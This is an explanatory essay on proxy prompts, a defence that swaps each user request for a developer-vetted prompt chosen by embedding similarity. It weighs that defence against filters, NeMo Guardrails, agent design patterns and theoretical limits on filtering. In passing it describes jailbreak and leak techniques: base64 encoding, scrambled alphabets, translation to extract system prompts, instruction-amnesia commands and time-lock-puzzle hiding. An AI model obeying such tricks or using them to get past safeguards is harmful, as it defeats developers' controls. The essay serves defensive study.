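# Replacing user requests with pre-approved prompts: jailbreak security and lost creativity in language model assistants

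## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A proxy prompt is a text that a developer wrote and checked in advance, and that software sends to a language model in place of the user's request. Language models are the programs that write the replies in assistants such as ChatGPT. The software picks the approved prompt closest in meaning to what the user typed, so, unlike in most assistants, the user's own words never reach the model. Contributors to OpenAI's developer forum proposed the method as a defence against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model produce what its developer forbids. They also warned that it would make the model less creative.

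### What the contributors wrote

The thread *How to avoid GPTs give out it's instruction?* contains the fullest statement of the claim. GPTs are custom versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions. About a week after their launch, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote in *Exploring GPTs* that they had at first seemed to him little more than standard GPT-4 with some ready-made prompts. People who built GPTs found that strangers could often get the instructions just by asking the GPT for them.

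One contributor to the thread gave examples of how users get past filters. A user can send a request in base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, so that a filter for forbidden words finds none. Or the user can teach the model a scrambled alphabet with a few examples and continue the conversation in it. The contributor thought such tricks were endless, and concluded that "the only way to actually secure the system" was to match every input to a safe, predefined one. The drawbacks are that this "may severely hamper the creativity" of the model and that somebody has to write all the safe inputs. The contributor called this approach "proxy prompts", or a walled garden, and held that in theory there was no real way to jailbreak it.

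An older thread, *API to Prevent Prompt Injection & Jailbreaks*, has a cruder form of the idea. A contributor suggested mapping "make dynamite" to "make a rainbow birthday cake", so that the model would answer the cake request and receive nothing that revealed the original one. The contributor was not very worried about dynamite, since anyone can find recipes with a web search or in a library. A later post in the thread describes the general version, in which every request goes through the matching step. It calls this the "complete isolation case", which is "100% safe" but "100% boring".

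In the birthday cake example, only the person who wanted dynamite loses anything, so the loss looks smaller than it is. When software replaces every request, someone who wanted a limerick about dynamite or a short history of Alfred Nobel's factories also gets whatever is on the approved list. The complaint about boredom concerns these users, who asked for nothing forbidden.

The dates are approximate. The older thread probably opened before July 2023, because a thread with a higher forum number, *Getting Frustrated*, has an entry by EricGT (2023) from 2 July of that year. The exchange around "100% boring" continued until at least November 2023, because people in it discuss custom GPTs, which OpenAI launched that month. The post about hampered creativity came shortly after one by polepole (2024) of 30 August 2024. A reply in the older thread credits the birthday cake suggestion to a user named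 curt.kennedy, and the description of complete isolation answers a question put to "Curt". The same person probably wrote the 2024 post, which introduces the term "proxy prompts" with "I call this", but the posts do not confirm this.

In the older thread, the person who proposed the method recommended proxy prompts only for the very cautious, and perhaps for plain business interfaces that nobody expects to be impressive. They advised most developers to do their best and keep building.

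One developer in that thread took an approach that fits this advice. The developer had a 100-character text box for the name of a dish and asked how to stop users from typing a question about the weather instead. Another participant suggested giving a small, cheap model five or ten examples of suitable entries, having it answer yes or no to each new one, and sending a stock message whenever it answered no. The developer eventually built an assistant that received the dish name exactly as the user typed it and returned a range of calories (126 to 154 for French toast). The developer therefore still let the assistant read users' own words, even though the task was very narrow and a description of complete isolation was available. It's only one case, but it suggests that people on the forum treated isolation more as an extreme option than as a design to copy.

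### Prompts, system prompts and embeddings

A prompt is the text a model receives. In a commercial assistant, it usually includes the user's request and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the developer that the user normally doesn't see. For example, the developer might instruct the model to act as a customer service agent for a particular shop.

The model receives both as text, which causes much of the security trouble. TechRadar's *ChatGPT won't let you give it instruction amnesia anymore* describes how users could tell a chatbot to forget all its instructions and so turn a shop's assistant back into a general one. OpenAI responded by making the model give priority to the developer's instructions, a method it called an instruction hierarchy. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, tested the version in GPT-4o mini in July 2024. He concluded, as quoted by Willison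 in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, that system instructions are "still not a security boundary". The forum post about proxy prompts appeared some weeks later, and its low opinion of defences that rely on the model's good behaviour was not unusual then and isn't now. In 2026 Willison quoted a news report on a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US government, in which the reporter conceded that "perfect jailbreak resistance may be impossible".

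Proxy prompts need a way to tell which approved prompt lies closest to a request, and this is the job of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, which a separate model computes so that texts of similar meaning end up close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b* it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

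where the top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. The value is 1 when both embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings typically have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

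Embeddings can pick up differences that a count of words misses. According to *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024), jailbreaks and ordinary prompts use much the same words and short runs of words, but their embeddings differ enough to train a detector on. A detector passes the user's own text to the model when it finds nothing wrong, so any jailbreak it fails to recognise gets through. With proxy prompts, the embedding is used only to choose which approved prompt the model gets.

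### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and leaks

The forum threads run together several attacks that differ in who carries them out and what they are after.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get content that the model is supposed to withhold. CERT/CC, a coordination centre that publishes notices about software vulnerabilities, describes jailbreaks that bypass the safety guidelines of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's assistant. It rates their severity as low on their own, but says a motivated attacker could use them to obtain material on weapons, controlled substances, phishing emails or malware.

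A prompt injection is an instruction placed in text that a model processes, intended to divert the model from its task. Willison (2023) defines it as an attack on applications built on top of language models, and the victim may well be the user. An early example in OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* is a Wikipedia article edited to include commands for any AI agent that visits the page. As models became less likely to follow bare commands, attackers turned to social engineering. OpenAI's later example is an email that reads like an ordinary follow-up about restructuring documents, with a few action items for the recipient. Some forum contributors also use "prompt injection" for hostile instructions that the user types directly into the chat box, which is partly why the discussion is hard to follow.

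A leak exposes the system prompt, which may contain business rules or other things the developer wants to keep private. *ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026) explains why the common protections fail. A developer can block every reply that repeats a run of words from the system prompt, but the attacker can then avoid the overlap by asking for the prompt in translation. Anthropic's *Reduce prompt leak* says that no method is foolproof, and recommends leak-proofing only where it is absolutely necessary, since the extra instructions can make the model worse at the rest of its task. This is a small trade-off between security and quality, though it affects performance in general rather than creativity in particular.

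Zhuang and colleagues propose a similarly named defence that replaces the developer's system prompt with a scrambled equivalent, so that anyone who steals the prompt gets nothing usable. The user's request still reaches the model unchanged, whereas proxy prompts replace that request.

The claim about proxy prompts is that nobody could jailbreak an assistant that uses them. Its clearest statement appears in a thread about leaks, but the author wrote about jailbreaking throughout. Proxy prompts also give some protection against leaks, because a request to print the system prompt would be swapped like any other, as would hostile instructions typed into the chat box. Swapping the user's request doesn't remove instructions hidden in a web page or an email. If an approved prompt tells the model to summarise the user's latest messages, the model also receives the text of those messages, which the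 developer hasn't vetted.

### The argument, step by step

None of the contributors laid out the reasoning in full, but it comes to this:

1. A user cannot jailbreak a model that receives only text the developer has vetted.
2. What a model can create depends on what someone asks of it.
3. A fixed list of approved prompts leaves out much of what people would ask.

Therefore a developer who secures a model in this way pays for the security with creativity.

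Nobody in these posts reports testing any step of the argument, either by counting the attacks stopped or by comparing what the model wrote with and without the list. The argument therefore depends on its premises alone, which are of rather different kinds.

The premise about vetted text is nearly a logical truth, and Glukhov and colleagues have defended a version of it in academic work. An example in the documentation of LMQL, a programming language for working with language models, shows why it is attractive. The system prompt in the example contains a secret phrase and an instruction to reveal it to any user who asks. A separate function replaces any message containing a disallowed phrase with an instruction to refuse. The model then does not reveal the secret, despite its system prompt, because it never receives the question. In *How do I stop the chat response from providing the prompt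 verbatim?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a contributor similarly advised catching the unwanted question with a keyword or semantic search and answering it before anything goes to the model.

Both schemes depend on recognising the bad request, and a question encoded in base64 could get past a list of phrases. Proxy prompts remove that dependence by replacing every request. They depend instead on the word "only" in the premise, and the dish-name box shows how soon a developer may want to relax it. A developer could conceivably list one approved prompt for every dish in the world, but it's much easier to let the user type the name, and then the model receives text that nobody vetted.

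It seems obvious that a model's output depends on the request, but less obvious how much the output changes when software replaces the request with a similar one. François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted by Willison, compares a model to a database of millions of small programs and a prompt to a search query in it. The database is continuous, so a slightly different query leads to a program that behaves in nearly, but not exactly, the same way. This is only an analogy, but if it is roughly right, it supports the forum's claim less than one might expect. Every swap would lose some of what the user wanted, but the loss could be slight when the list contains a close match, and large only when the nearest approved prompt is very different.

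A lot therefore depends on how much the list leaves out, which is an empirical question and will vary with the application. The contributor who proposed proxy prompts recognized that creativity suffers less as a developer approves more prompts, so "100% boring" describes a short list. The posts leave open how quickly the boredom fades as the list grows and how much work each added prompt takes.

The three premises support only the conclusion that whoever uses proxy prompts gives up some creativity. The 2024 post also calls this method the only way to secure a system, which would mean that every developer who wants security has to accept the loss. That claim assumes that all the alternatives fail, and a few examples of filters that users have beaten can't establish this. Whether the alternatives fail also depends on what counts as secure. A developer who insists on a guarantee has few options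 besides isolation, but one who can accept an occasional successful jailbreak has more and may not need to give up open input.

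## How a proxy prompt handles a request

*API to Prevent Prompt Injection & Jailbreaks* explains the method in three sentences. A working version involves a few more decisions, mostly about how to handle requests that match none of the pre-approved prompts.

### From the request to the approved prompt

The developer first writes and tests the list of approved prompts. Because the list is finite, the developer can run every prompt through the model repeatedly and read the replies, which nobody can do for everything users might type. If a prompt sometimes produces a bad reply, the developer rewords or drops it. The results hold only for the model tested, so a developer who switches models has to test again.

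An embedding model then embeds each approved prompt, and the software stores the results. Users don't usually phrase requests the way a developer phrases instructions. The embedding of "What should I eat tonight?" may not be very close to that of "Suggest something to cook for dinner", even though the second is a fine replacement for the first. A developer can deal with this by storing a few sample requests with each approved prompt and comparing new requests with the samples.

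When a request comes in, the software embeds it with the same model it used for the stored items, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable. It then computes the cosine similarity between the request and every stored item, and picks the item with the highest score. LMQL's *Defending Against Prompt Injections*, which uses the same calculation to catch forbidden questions, describes it as typically needing little computing power, even on a computer without a graphics processor.

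The forum version then sends the highest-scoring prompt without further checks. But some prompt always scores highest, so a question about the weather would get an approved prompt even if the whole list were about food. A practical version therefore needs a threshold, and the software uses the fallback if the best score falls below it.

The threshold has no standard value. LMQL's example uses 0.7. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard*, the manual for a commercial filter, lists a default of 0.65. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, which documents a toolkit, gives 0.75 and recommends 0.8 for developers who see too many wrong matches. NVIDIA warns that the right value depends on the model, so developers have to collect some requests, decide where each should go, and adjust the threshold until most go there.

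The fallback can be a stock reply, a list of things the assistant can do, or a transfer to a person. NICE's *Set Up NLU and Action Fallback*, part of the manual for a customer service product, describes a fallback that starts when the bot's confidence that it has understood the customer drops below a threshold. One of the sample bot replies offers to transfer a frustrated customer to a human agent.

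Sending unmatched requests to the language model would defeat the purpose of a proxy-prompt system. NVIDIA's toolkit does this when the developer sets no fallback, and the model then interprets any request below the threshold. That is reasonable in a toolkit that doesn't guarantee isolation, but in a proxy-prompt system the model would receive the requests least like anything the developer planned for, and an attacker can easily write one.

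If the request does match, the model receives the approved prompt and replies to it. Many assistants also send the model a record of the chat with each new message. This record must contain the approved prompts in place of what the user typed, or the user's words will reach the model one turn late. A follow-up question such as "And with maple syrup?" is hard to match on its own. The software could embed it together with the previous request, but the developer would then have to test the matching on pairs of messages as well as on single ones.

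### An example with French toast

Suppose an assistant has two approved prompts:

- A: "Say how many calories a typical breakfast dish contains."
- B: "Suggest something to cook for dinner."

The embeddings in this example are invented and have only three entries, to keep the arithmetic short. A is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and B is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Every embedding here has length 1, so the cosine similarity is just the sum of the products. For "How fattening is French toast?", with the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), the similarity to A is

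0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

The table gives the scores for this request and two others, along with what the software does at three different thresholds.

| Request | Embedding | Score with A | Score with B | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How fattening is French toast?" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.36 | sends A | sends A | sends A |
| "What is the weather going to be?" | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.17 | 0.77 | sends B | fallback | fallback |
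| "A ballad in which French toast confesses to a crime" | (0.64, 0.6, 0.48) | 0.87 | 0.77 | sends A | sends A | fallback |

At a threshold of 0.75, a user who asks about the weather gets a suggestion for dinner. Raising the threshold to 0.85 fixes that, but the user who asked for a ballad still gets a calorie count. At 0.9, that user gets the fallback, a stock reply, which is probably better because it at least makes clear that the assistant can't help. No threshold would produce a ballad, because no prompt on the list asks for one, so the threshold only determines whether the request fails through a false match or a false block.

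Even the first request, which matches A very well, loses detail. The user asked about French toast, but the model receives only a question about a typical breakfast dish. The similarity score measures how close the request is to the approved prompt, but a close match may still not get the user an answer.

A longer list of prompts can give the user the right kind of text but still lose the specific idea in the request. Suppose the developer adds C, "Write a ballad about something people eat for breakfast", with the embedding (0.64, 0.48, 0.6). The ballad request scores 0.99 with C, and the other two requests keep the same nearest prompts as before. The third user now gets a ballad, even at a threshold of 0.9. However, it might be about porridge, and it won't include a confession unless the model happens to add one.

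With two approved prompts and a fallback, only three things can happen, whatever the user types. With 1,000 approved prompts and a fallback, there are 1,001 possible outcomes, so even a full page of text from the user passes to the model at most log₂ 1001, or about 10, bits of information, roughly as much as two random letters of the alphabet.

### How much of the user's text reaches the model

Proxy prompts are easy to confuse with other defences that process a user's prompt before it reaches the model. The notation in *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a defence that rewrites prompts, is useful for comparing them. The user submits a prompt *p*, the defence applies a transformation *T*, and the model responds to *T*(*p*). The defences differ in what *T* can return.

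| Design | What the model receives | What comes of the ballad request |
|---|---|---|
| Open input | *p* itself | The ballad |
| Filter | *p*, or nothing | The ballad, or a refusal |
| Rewriting | A new text generated from *p* | Probably a ballad, with whatever details survive the rewriting |
| Slots | An approved prompt with a few words from *p* in it | The calories in French toast, or the fallback |
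| Proxy prompt | An approved prompt and nothing from *p* | The calories in a typical breakfast dish, or the fallback |

A filter can use the same calculation as a proxy-prompt system. With WSO2's product, a developer who wants an assistant to discuss only programming can list allowed phrases such as "write code" and "debug this function." The software embeds each incoming prompt and compares it with these phrases. If none is similar enough, it returns the message "Prompt did not match any allowed phrases." Otherwise, it sends the user's own prompt to the model. The only difference in a proxy-prompt system is that it would send the allowed phrase instead.

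This small difference reverses the effect of a loose threshold. If the French toast assistant used a filter with a threshold of 0.85, the ballad request would pass and the user would get the ballad, even though the nearest item on the list was about calories. A loose threshold therefore makes a filter more useful to ordinary users but also lets more attacks through. In a proxy-prompt system, a loose threshold lets no attacker's text through, but ordinary users get more answers to questions they didn't ask.

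The entry "Nothing" in the table doesn't hold for every filter, because some let the model see the request and withhold only the reply. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), the system sends each request to the model and the defence at the same time. If the model finishes first, the system holds the reply until the defence has decided whether to pass or block the request. This presumably saves time, and it makes no difference to the user if the model can only write text.

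LMQL's example replaces only the forbidden questions, so it is a mixture of a filter and a proxy-prompt system. LMQL suggests that developers could use the same method to keep an assistant on topic, by replacing every unrelated message with a default one. It acknowledges that a sufficiently motivated attacker can get around the check.

Rewriting is harder to tell apart from proxy prompts, because in both cases the model receives something other than what the user typed. But a rewriter can produce any number of texts, so the developer can't read them all beforehand, and parts of an attack may survive in the new version. *AlcaTRAz* explicitly doesn't claim to withstand attackers who know its rewriting rule and tailor their prompts to it. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 papers on prompt security, divides defences into detection, which flags suspicious text, and mitigation,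 which intervenes to neutralise it. Filters count as detection and rewriting as mitigation. Proxy prompts would also count as mitigation, although they discard the user's text rather than neutralise it.

Slots fix the most obvious defect of the French toast example. If prompt A reads "Say how many calories [dish] contains", the software can copy "French toast" from the request into the slot. How much control this gives the user depends on what the slot accepts. If it accepts only names from the developer's own list of 500 dishes, the prompt is equivalent to 500 approved prompts, and the model still receives only vetted text. But if it accepts any 100 characters, like the dish-name box in the forum thread, a user can fit in a short instruction, and the guarantee then depends on how the model responds to it.

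### Two patterns for agents

Researchers have proposed similar designs for agents, which are models that can use tools such as a database or an email account. Because an agent can act through these tools, a successful prompt injection can do more damage than a bad reply. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of building agents that resist such attacks. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Two of the patterns closely resemble proxy prompts.

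In the action-selector pattern, the model translates each request into one or more actions from a fixed list and never sees what those actions return. For example, a customer service agent might be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order, or refer the customer to the settings panel to change a password. The actions can also be templates, such as a database query with gaps for the model to fill in. These templates correspond to approved prompts with slots.

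In the action-selector pattern, the model reads what the user typed but can only choose an action from a list, so the most an attacker can achieve is to make it choose a different one. Proxy prompts restrict the model's input but not what it writes in reply. An assistant built strictly on the action-selector pattern would therefore be even less creative than one with proxy prompts, which can produce a ballad if the list of approved prompts includes a request for one.

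Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the pattern to a chatbot for a furniture shop. One danger they consider is a "screenshot attack", in which a user gets the chatbot to write something off-topic or insulting about the company and then publishes it. One possible defence is a classifier that checks whether a query is about furniture. However, it makes a single decision about the whole prompt, so an attacker may get an unrelated question through by combining it with one about sofas.

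The stricter alternative is an allowlist of requests that a well-meaning customer might make. The system checks whether the incoming prompt is similar enough to one of them, for instance by comparing embeddings with cosine similarity, then executes the request and returns the result. The description doesn't make clear whether the system executes the customer's version of the request or the one on the list. It is probably the one on the list, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that attackers can manipulate embeddings but that everything on the allowlist is presumably safe to execute. A safe list would not protect a system that acted on the customer's own words. If so, the design is the forum's proxy prompt with an action in place of the prompt, and it is the closest thing to an academic description of the method in the published posts and papers.

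They note the same kind of drawback as the forum contributors. The system will wrongly block a customer's harmless request if the developers didn't think of it and it resembles nothing on the list. Another of their case studies is an assistant that finds and organises files on a computer. They judge that the action-selector pattern pushes most of the work there into designing the commands and mostly loses the benefit of a model that can cope with vague searches. They call this a loss of utility and don't mention creativity, but the cause is the same.

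The second related pattern is context minimization, in which the system removes the user's prompt after the model has read it. For example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds instructions intended to make it offer a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query for the latest offers. The system then deletes the customer's prompt, and the model writes its reply from the query results, without the discount instructions in its context.

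This protects the reply, but the customer's words can still influence the query, so the amount of protection depends on which queries the model can write. If it can only choose from a fixed list, the customer's words can affect the reply only through that choice. This is nearly a proxy-prompt system, with a language model doing the matching instead of embeddings. A language model may well be better at working out what a customer wants, but the customer can also try to manipulate its choice.

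### NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit that sits between the user and the model and controls the conversation according to the developer's rules. Its central idea is the canonical form, a short phrase in ordinary language that captures a message's meaning (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, *NeMo Guardrails*, 2023). The toolkit handles each message in three stages, which NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* illustrates with an assistant that answers questions about a report on employment.

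1. The user asks how many unemployed people there were in March. The software searches the developer's sample messages for the five most similar ones and puts them in a prompt, together with their canonical forms and the conversation so far. The model then gives the canonical form of the new message, here "ask about headline numbers".
2. The software looks for a rule that applies to this form. If the developer has written one, it determines the next step. If not, the model proposes a step, using the most similar rules as examples.
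3. The model writes the reply. In the example, it finds the figure of 8.4 million in the report.

Older dialogue systems also sort messages into categories, called intents, but their designers fix the intents, and usually the replies, in advance. According to Rebedea and colleagues, this gives tight control over the conversation but makes the system rigid and takes a lot of human effort. Canonical forms are more flexible because the developer supplies some and the model can generate others when a message doesn't fit them. For example, if the developer of a travel assistant has written a rule for booking bus tickets, the model should be able to produce a similar one for a user who wants to book a flight.

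Proxy prompts are closer to the older systems in their input, which is limited to a closed list, and closer to NeMo Guardrails in their output, which a language model writes. NeMo's normal settings don't isolate the model from the user's text. The sample prompt in NVIDIA's guide contains the user's question word for word, so a jailbreak typed into the chat box would reach the model in the first stage.

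The toolkit also has an "embeddings only" option, which is much closer to the forum's method. It assigns the canonical form by similarity to the stored samples, without calling the model. NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference* still lists the option, with its own threshold and fallback settings, but it is off by default. NVIDIA presents it as a way to increase speed and recommends it only for developers who have provided enough examples. Rebedea and colleagues found that even the normal method needs at least three examples per canonical form to work well. To turn the option into a proxy-prompt system, a developer would have to set a fixed fallback and keep the user's text out of the prompt for the final reply.

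The result would then depend entirely on the matching. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) describes even the normal version of the toolkit as closely tied in its effectiveness to how well the nearest-neighbour search performs. In that version, though, the search only supplies examples and the model can ignore an unsuitable one, whereas nothing corrects a bad match when the toolkit uses embeddings alone.

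NeMo Guardrails uses two filters against jailbreaks. One has a language model judge whether the user's message would make a model break its moderation policies, and the other has it judge whether the finished reply is legal, ethical and harmless. Rebedea and colleagues tested the filters on 200 prompts, half of them harmful and half helpful. GPT-3.5 Turbo blocked 93 per cent of the harmful prompts without the filters. With both filters, close to 99 per cent were blocked, along with 2 per cent of the helpful prompts. For an older model, text-davinci-003, the filters raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 24 to 97 per cent, but also blocked 5 per cent of the helpful ones. The harmful prompts came from an existing collection and were not written to get past these filters, so the figures probably overstate how well the filters work. Rebedea and colleagues recommend against relying on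 the toolkit alone for safety.

The three stages also made replies take about three times as long and cost about three times as much as an ordinary call to the model, although later versions can combine them into one call. A proxy-prompt system needs only an embedding and one call. NVIDIA has since added a faster engine, IORails, which mainly checks what goes into and comes out of the model and its tools. *Engine Feature Support* shows that IORails doesn't run the rules based on canonical forms, so developers who want to steer a conversation with them still have to use the older engine. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, such a check has been able to explicitly allow, block or transform a message since version 0.24.0, so the toolkit can both filter and rewrite messages.

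## Whether approved prompts stop jailbreaks

The first premise of the forum's argument is that a user cannot jailbreak a model that receives only text the developer has vetted. Theoretical work on filters indirectly supports this premise. The work suggests that filtering requests by meaning can't guarantee security, and that a closed list of approved prompts is one of the few ways around this problem.

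### Why judging by meaning gives no guarantee

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe every control on a model's inputs or outputs as a function. The provider chooses a set *P* of permitted texts, and the function turns any text *x* into

f(*x*) = *x* if *x* is in *P*, and *x*′ otherwise,

where *x*′ is some permitted text, such as "I am unable to answer". They call this censorship, whatever the provider's reasons for it. Filters fit the definition, and so do proxy prompts. In a proxy-prompt system, *P* is the list of approved prompts, and since hardly anyone types one of them word for word, the system replaces nearly every request.

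A provider can define *P* by meaning, for instance by permitting only texts that don't explain how to commit a crime. Glukhov and colleagues call this semantic censorship. Defining *P* by the characters in the text, for instance by banning every text that contains a word on a list, is syntactic censorship. Providers mostly care about meaning, but Glukhov and colleagues argue that no algorithm can apply a rule about meaning correctly to every text.

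The argument starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs do rather than how their code is written. If a question about a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever prints a certain forbidden sentence, has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, then no algorithm can answer it correctly for all programs. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable.

No checker can always tell whether a program prints the forbidden sentence. If one existed, it could be used to find out whether any other program, Q, eventually finishes. Someone could write a new program that runs Q with its output switched off and then prints the sentence. The new program would print the sentence only if Q finishes, so checking it would reveal whether Q does. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

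This matters for language models because people give them code and ordinary-language instructions that amount to a program. To decide whether such a request is harmful, a filter must work out what carrying it out would produce. According to Glukhov and colleagues, the only general way to find out is to run the model.

They acknowledge that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply", because it concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, whereas real computers have finite memory and models accept texts of limited length. They point instead to the long struggle to detect malware as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the same paper, adds that some texts must defeat any checker, but that attackers may not be able to find or exploit them reliably. This is a large concession, because most developers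 would be happy with a filter that fails only on texts nobody can find, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule one out.

The paper's second argument does hold for texts of limited length, but it concerns the model's replies. If a user can have the model reply in a code that only the user can read, a checker can't tell harmless replies from disguised harmful ones and has to permit everything or nothing. In the worst case, a user can extract a forbidden text piece by piece even if the checker permits only two different replies. Both results assume that the user can give the model detailed instructions and that the model follows them accurately. Users can't give such instructions through proxy prompts, so a developer who uses them can also check the replies with more confidence than one who allows open input.

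### A limit based on cryptography

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* without relying on unlimited memory. They consider a filter with much less computing power than the model it protects, which is normal because a filter as large as the model would be slow and expensive.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that the sender can lock quickly but that nobody else can open without a long, fixed amount of computation. They prove that an attacker can hide a harmful instruction in such a puzzle inside a prompt. A sufficiently powerful model can open the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.

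The theorem proves only that some model exists for which every such filter fails. The model in the proof searches each prompt for a puzzle and follows any instructions it finds inside, and no developer would build such a model on purpose. Ball and colleagues admit that it may look contrived, but argue that artificial-looking flaws have led to real attacks before, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. The later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), also reports a small experiment with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. The filter Llama Guard 2 let through 34 per cent of them, and ShieldGemma let through 79 per cent. Both filters are small and no longer new, so larger, newer ones would probably do better. But these failures didn't require any cryptography, and they are better evidence about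 ordinary filters than the theorem is.

The theorem by Ball and colleagues doesn't seem to cover approved prompts. It requires innocent prompts to have high entropy, meaning that there are very many of them and the next one is hard to predict. A user's choice from 1,000 approved prompts carries at most about 10 bits of information, which is too little to contain a puzzle. This is an inference from the theorem's conditions, since Ball and colleagues don't discuss short fixed lists.

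The paper also shows that filters that modify a prompt before passing it on can fail in the same way. That result assumes that the modified prompt keeps the meaning of the original. It builds on research into watermarks, which are hidden marks in a text, and the paper notes that anyone free to delete the whole text would delete the watermark with it. A proxy-prompt system deletes the user's whole text, along with any hidden instruction in it.

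Companies and researchers mostly don't claim that filters guarantee security. OpenAI's *prompt injections* describes several layers of protection and says that attackers will probably keep developing new methods. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. According to a news report quoted on Slashdot, a 2026 conference paper argues that nobody can make language models fully secure.

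### Prompt Templates

In an appendix, Glukhov and colleagues describe Prompt Templates, a way to get a guarantee. The designer writes a fairly small collection of templates in advance, and a classifier, which can be another language model, picks the one that best fits the user's request. For an email assistant, the collection might include "Help me draft an email to [Recipient] regarding [Subject]" and "Check my calendar for availability on [Date/Time]". Templates can also cover incoming mail, so the assistant receives a standard sentence about a meeting request instead of the email itself.

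This resembles the forum's method but adds slots and uses a classifier instead of embeddings. As with approved prompts, the designer can test every template, including its effect on any other model or tool that receives it. The appendix suggests finding suitable templates by grouping users' past requests. It also acknowledges that the method rejects many safe texts because they aren't on the list.

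Ball and colleagues claim that their construction defeats, in the worst case, the syntactic filters discussed in this appendix. The claim seems right for filters that look for suspicious patterns in otherwise free text, but wrong for a short closed list of approved prompts, which has no room for hidden content. The appendix mainly proposes such a list.

The appendix ends with a more radical option, which is not to deploy a model at all. If the model always gives the same reply to the same template, the designer can run it once for each template and store the replies in a table. An attacker would then have no model to jailbreak. Glukhov and colleagues concede that such a table would be far less useful than a language model. The strictest proxy-prompt system is therefore hardly different from a page of frequently asked questions with good search. The model is worth running only if the developer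 wants varied replies or wants to give it input besides the approved prompt.

### Other text that reaches the model

Most of the trouble with the first premise comes from that additional text, and free-text slots are the obvious example.

Glukhov and colleagues define the variables in their templates as pointers to text stored elsewhere. The main model can handle "[Subject]" without receiving the words the user typed, and the system can pass those words to another tool later. The 2024 version also suggests that each variable should accept only options from a permitted set, which ordinary software then inserts into the finished reply. Both versions protect the main model, but a model that receives only "[Subject]" can't write much of an email beyond a greeting and some polite phrases, so some model has to read what the email is about to write the rest.

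The appendix suggests combining templates with the "dual LLM" pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe it, a privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but can't use tools. This is a sensible defence against prompt injection because hostile text can't trigger an action directly. It does much less against jailbreaks, because if the quarantined model writes the email and the user can read it, the user can try to jailbreak that model.

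Unvetted documents cause a similar problem, and users can exploit it too. If a shop's assistant has an approved prompt for summarising customer reviews, a user can post a review that contains hostile instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe another pattern, in which an agent has to commit to a plan before it reads any outside data. If the plan is to email today's schedule to the user's boss, hostile text in the calendar can't add a new step, but it can change what the email says. An approved prompt with an unvetted document gives roughly the same protection. It fixes the task but doesn't make the reply safe. A developer who wants the full guarantee has to vet the documents too, or leave them out.

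A chat history made up only of approved prompts and the model's own replies can still be a text that nobody has tested. With 1,000 approved prompts, there are a billion possible three-turn conversations. A prompt that is harmless on its own might get a bad reply after two others, particularly if it says something like "make it more extreme". A long conversation also gives the user more room to hide a message in their choice of prompts. Thirty choices from a list of 1,000 carry about 300 bits, although presumably only a very odd model would respond to a message in that form. The developer can avoid these problems by sending each approved prompt without the history, but then the assistant can't handle follow-up questions.

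### Choosing and combining approved prompts

An attacker who misleads the matching software gets only a different approved prompt, which they could probably have gotten by asking for it directly. This is also true when the matcher is a language model, as in Prompt Templates, as long as the surrounding software accepts only the number of a listed prompt from it. An attacker might jailbreak the matcher into writing something awful, but the surrounding software would discard it.

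This is reassuring only if every user is allowed to trigger every approved prompt. If the list includes "Show the last ten orders" or "Cancel this subscription", a wrong match can do real damage, and the matcher shouldn't decide who may do these things. Glukhov and colleagues suggest borrowing access controls from computer security. Every user, model and tool gets a security level, and a tool carries out instructions only from users or models at its own level or higher. Ordinary software can enforce this rule however the user words the request.

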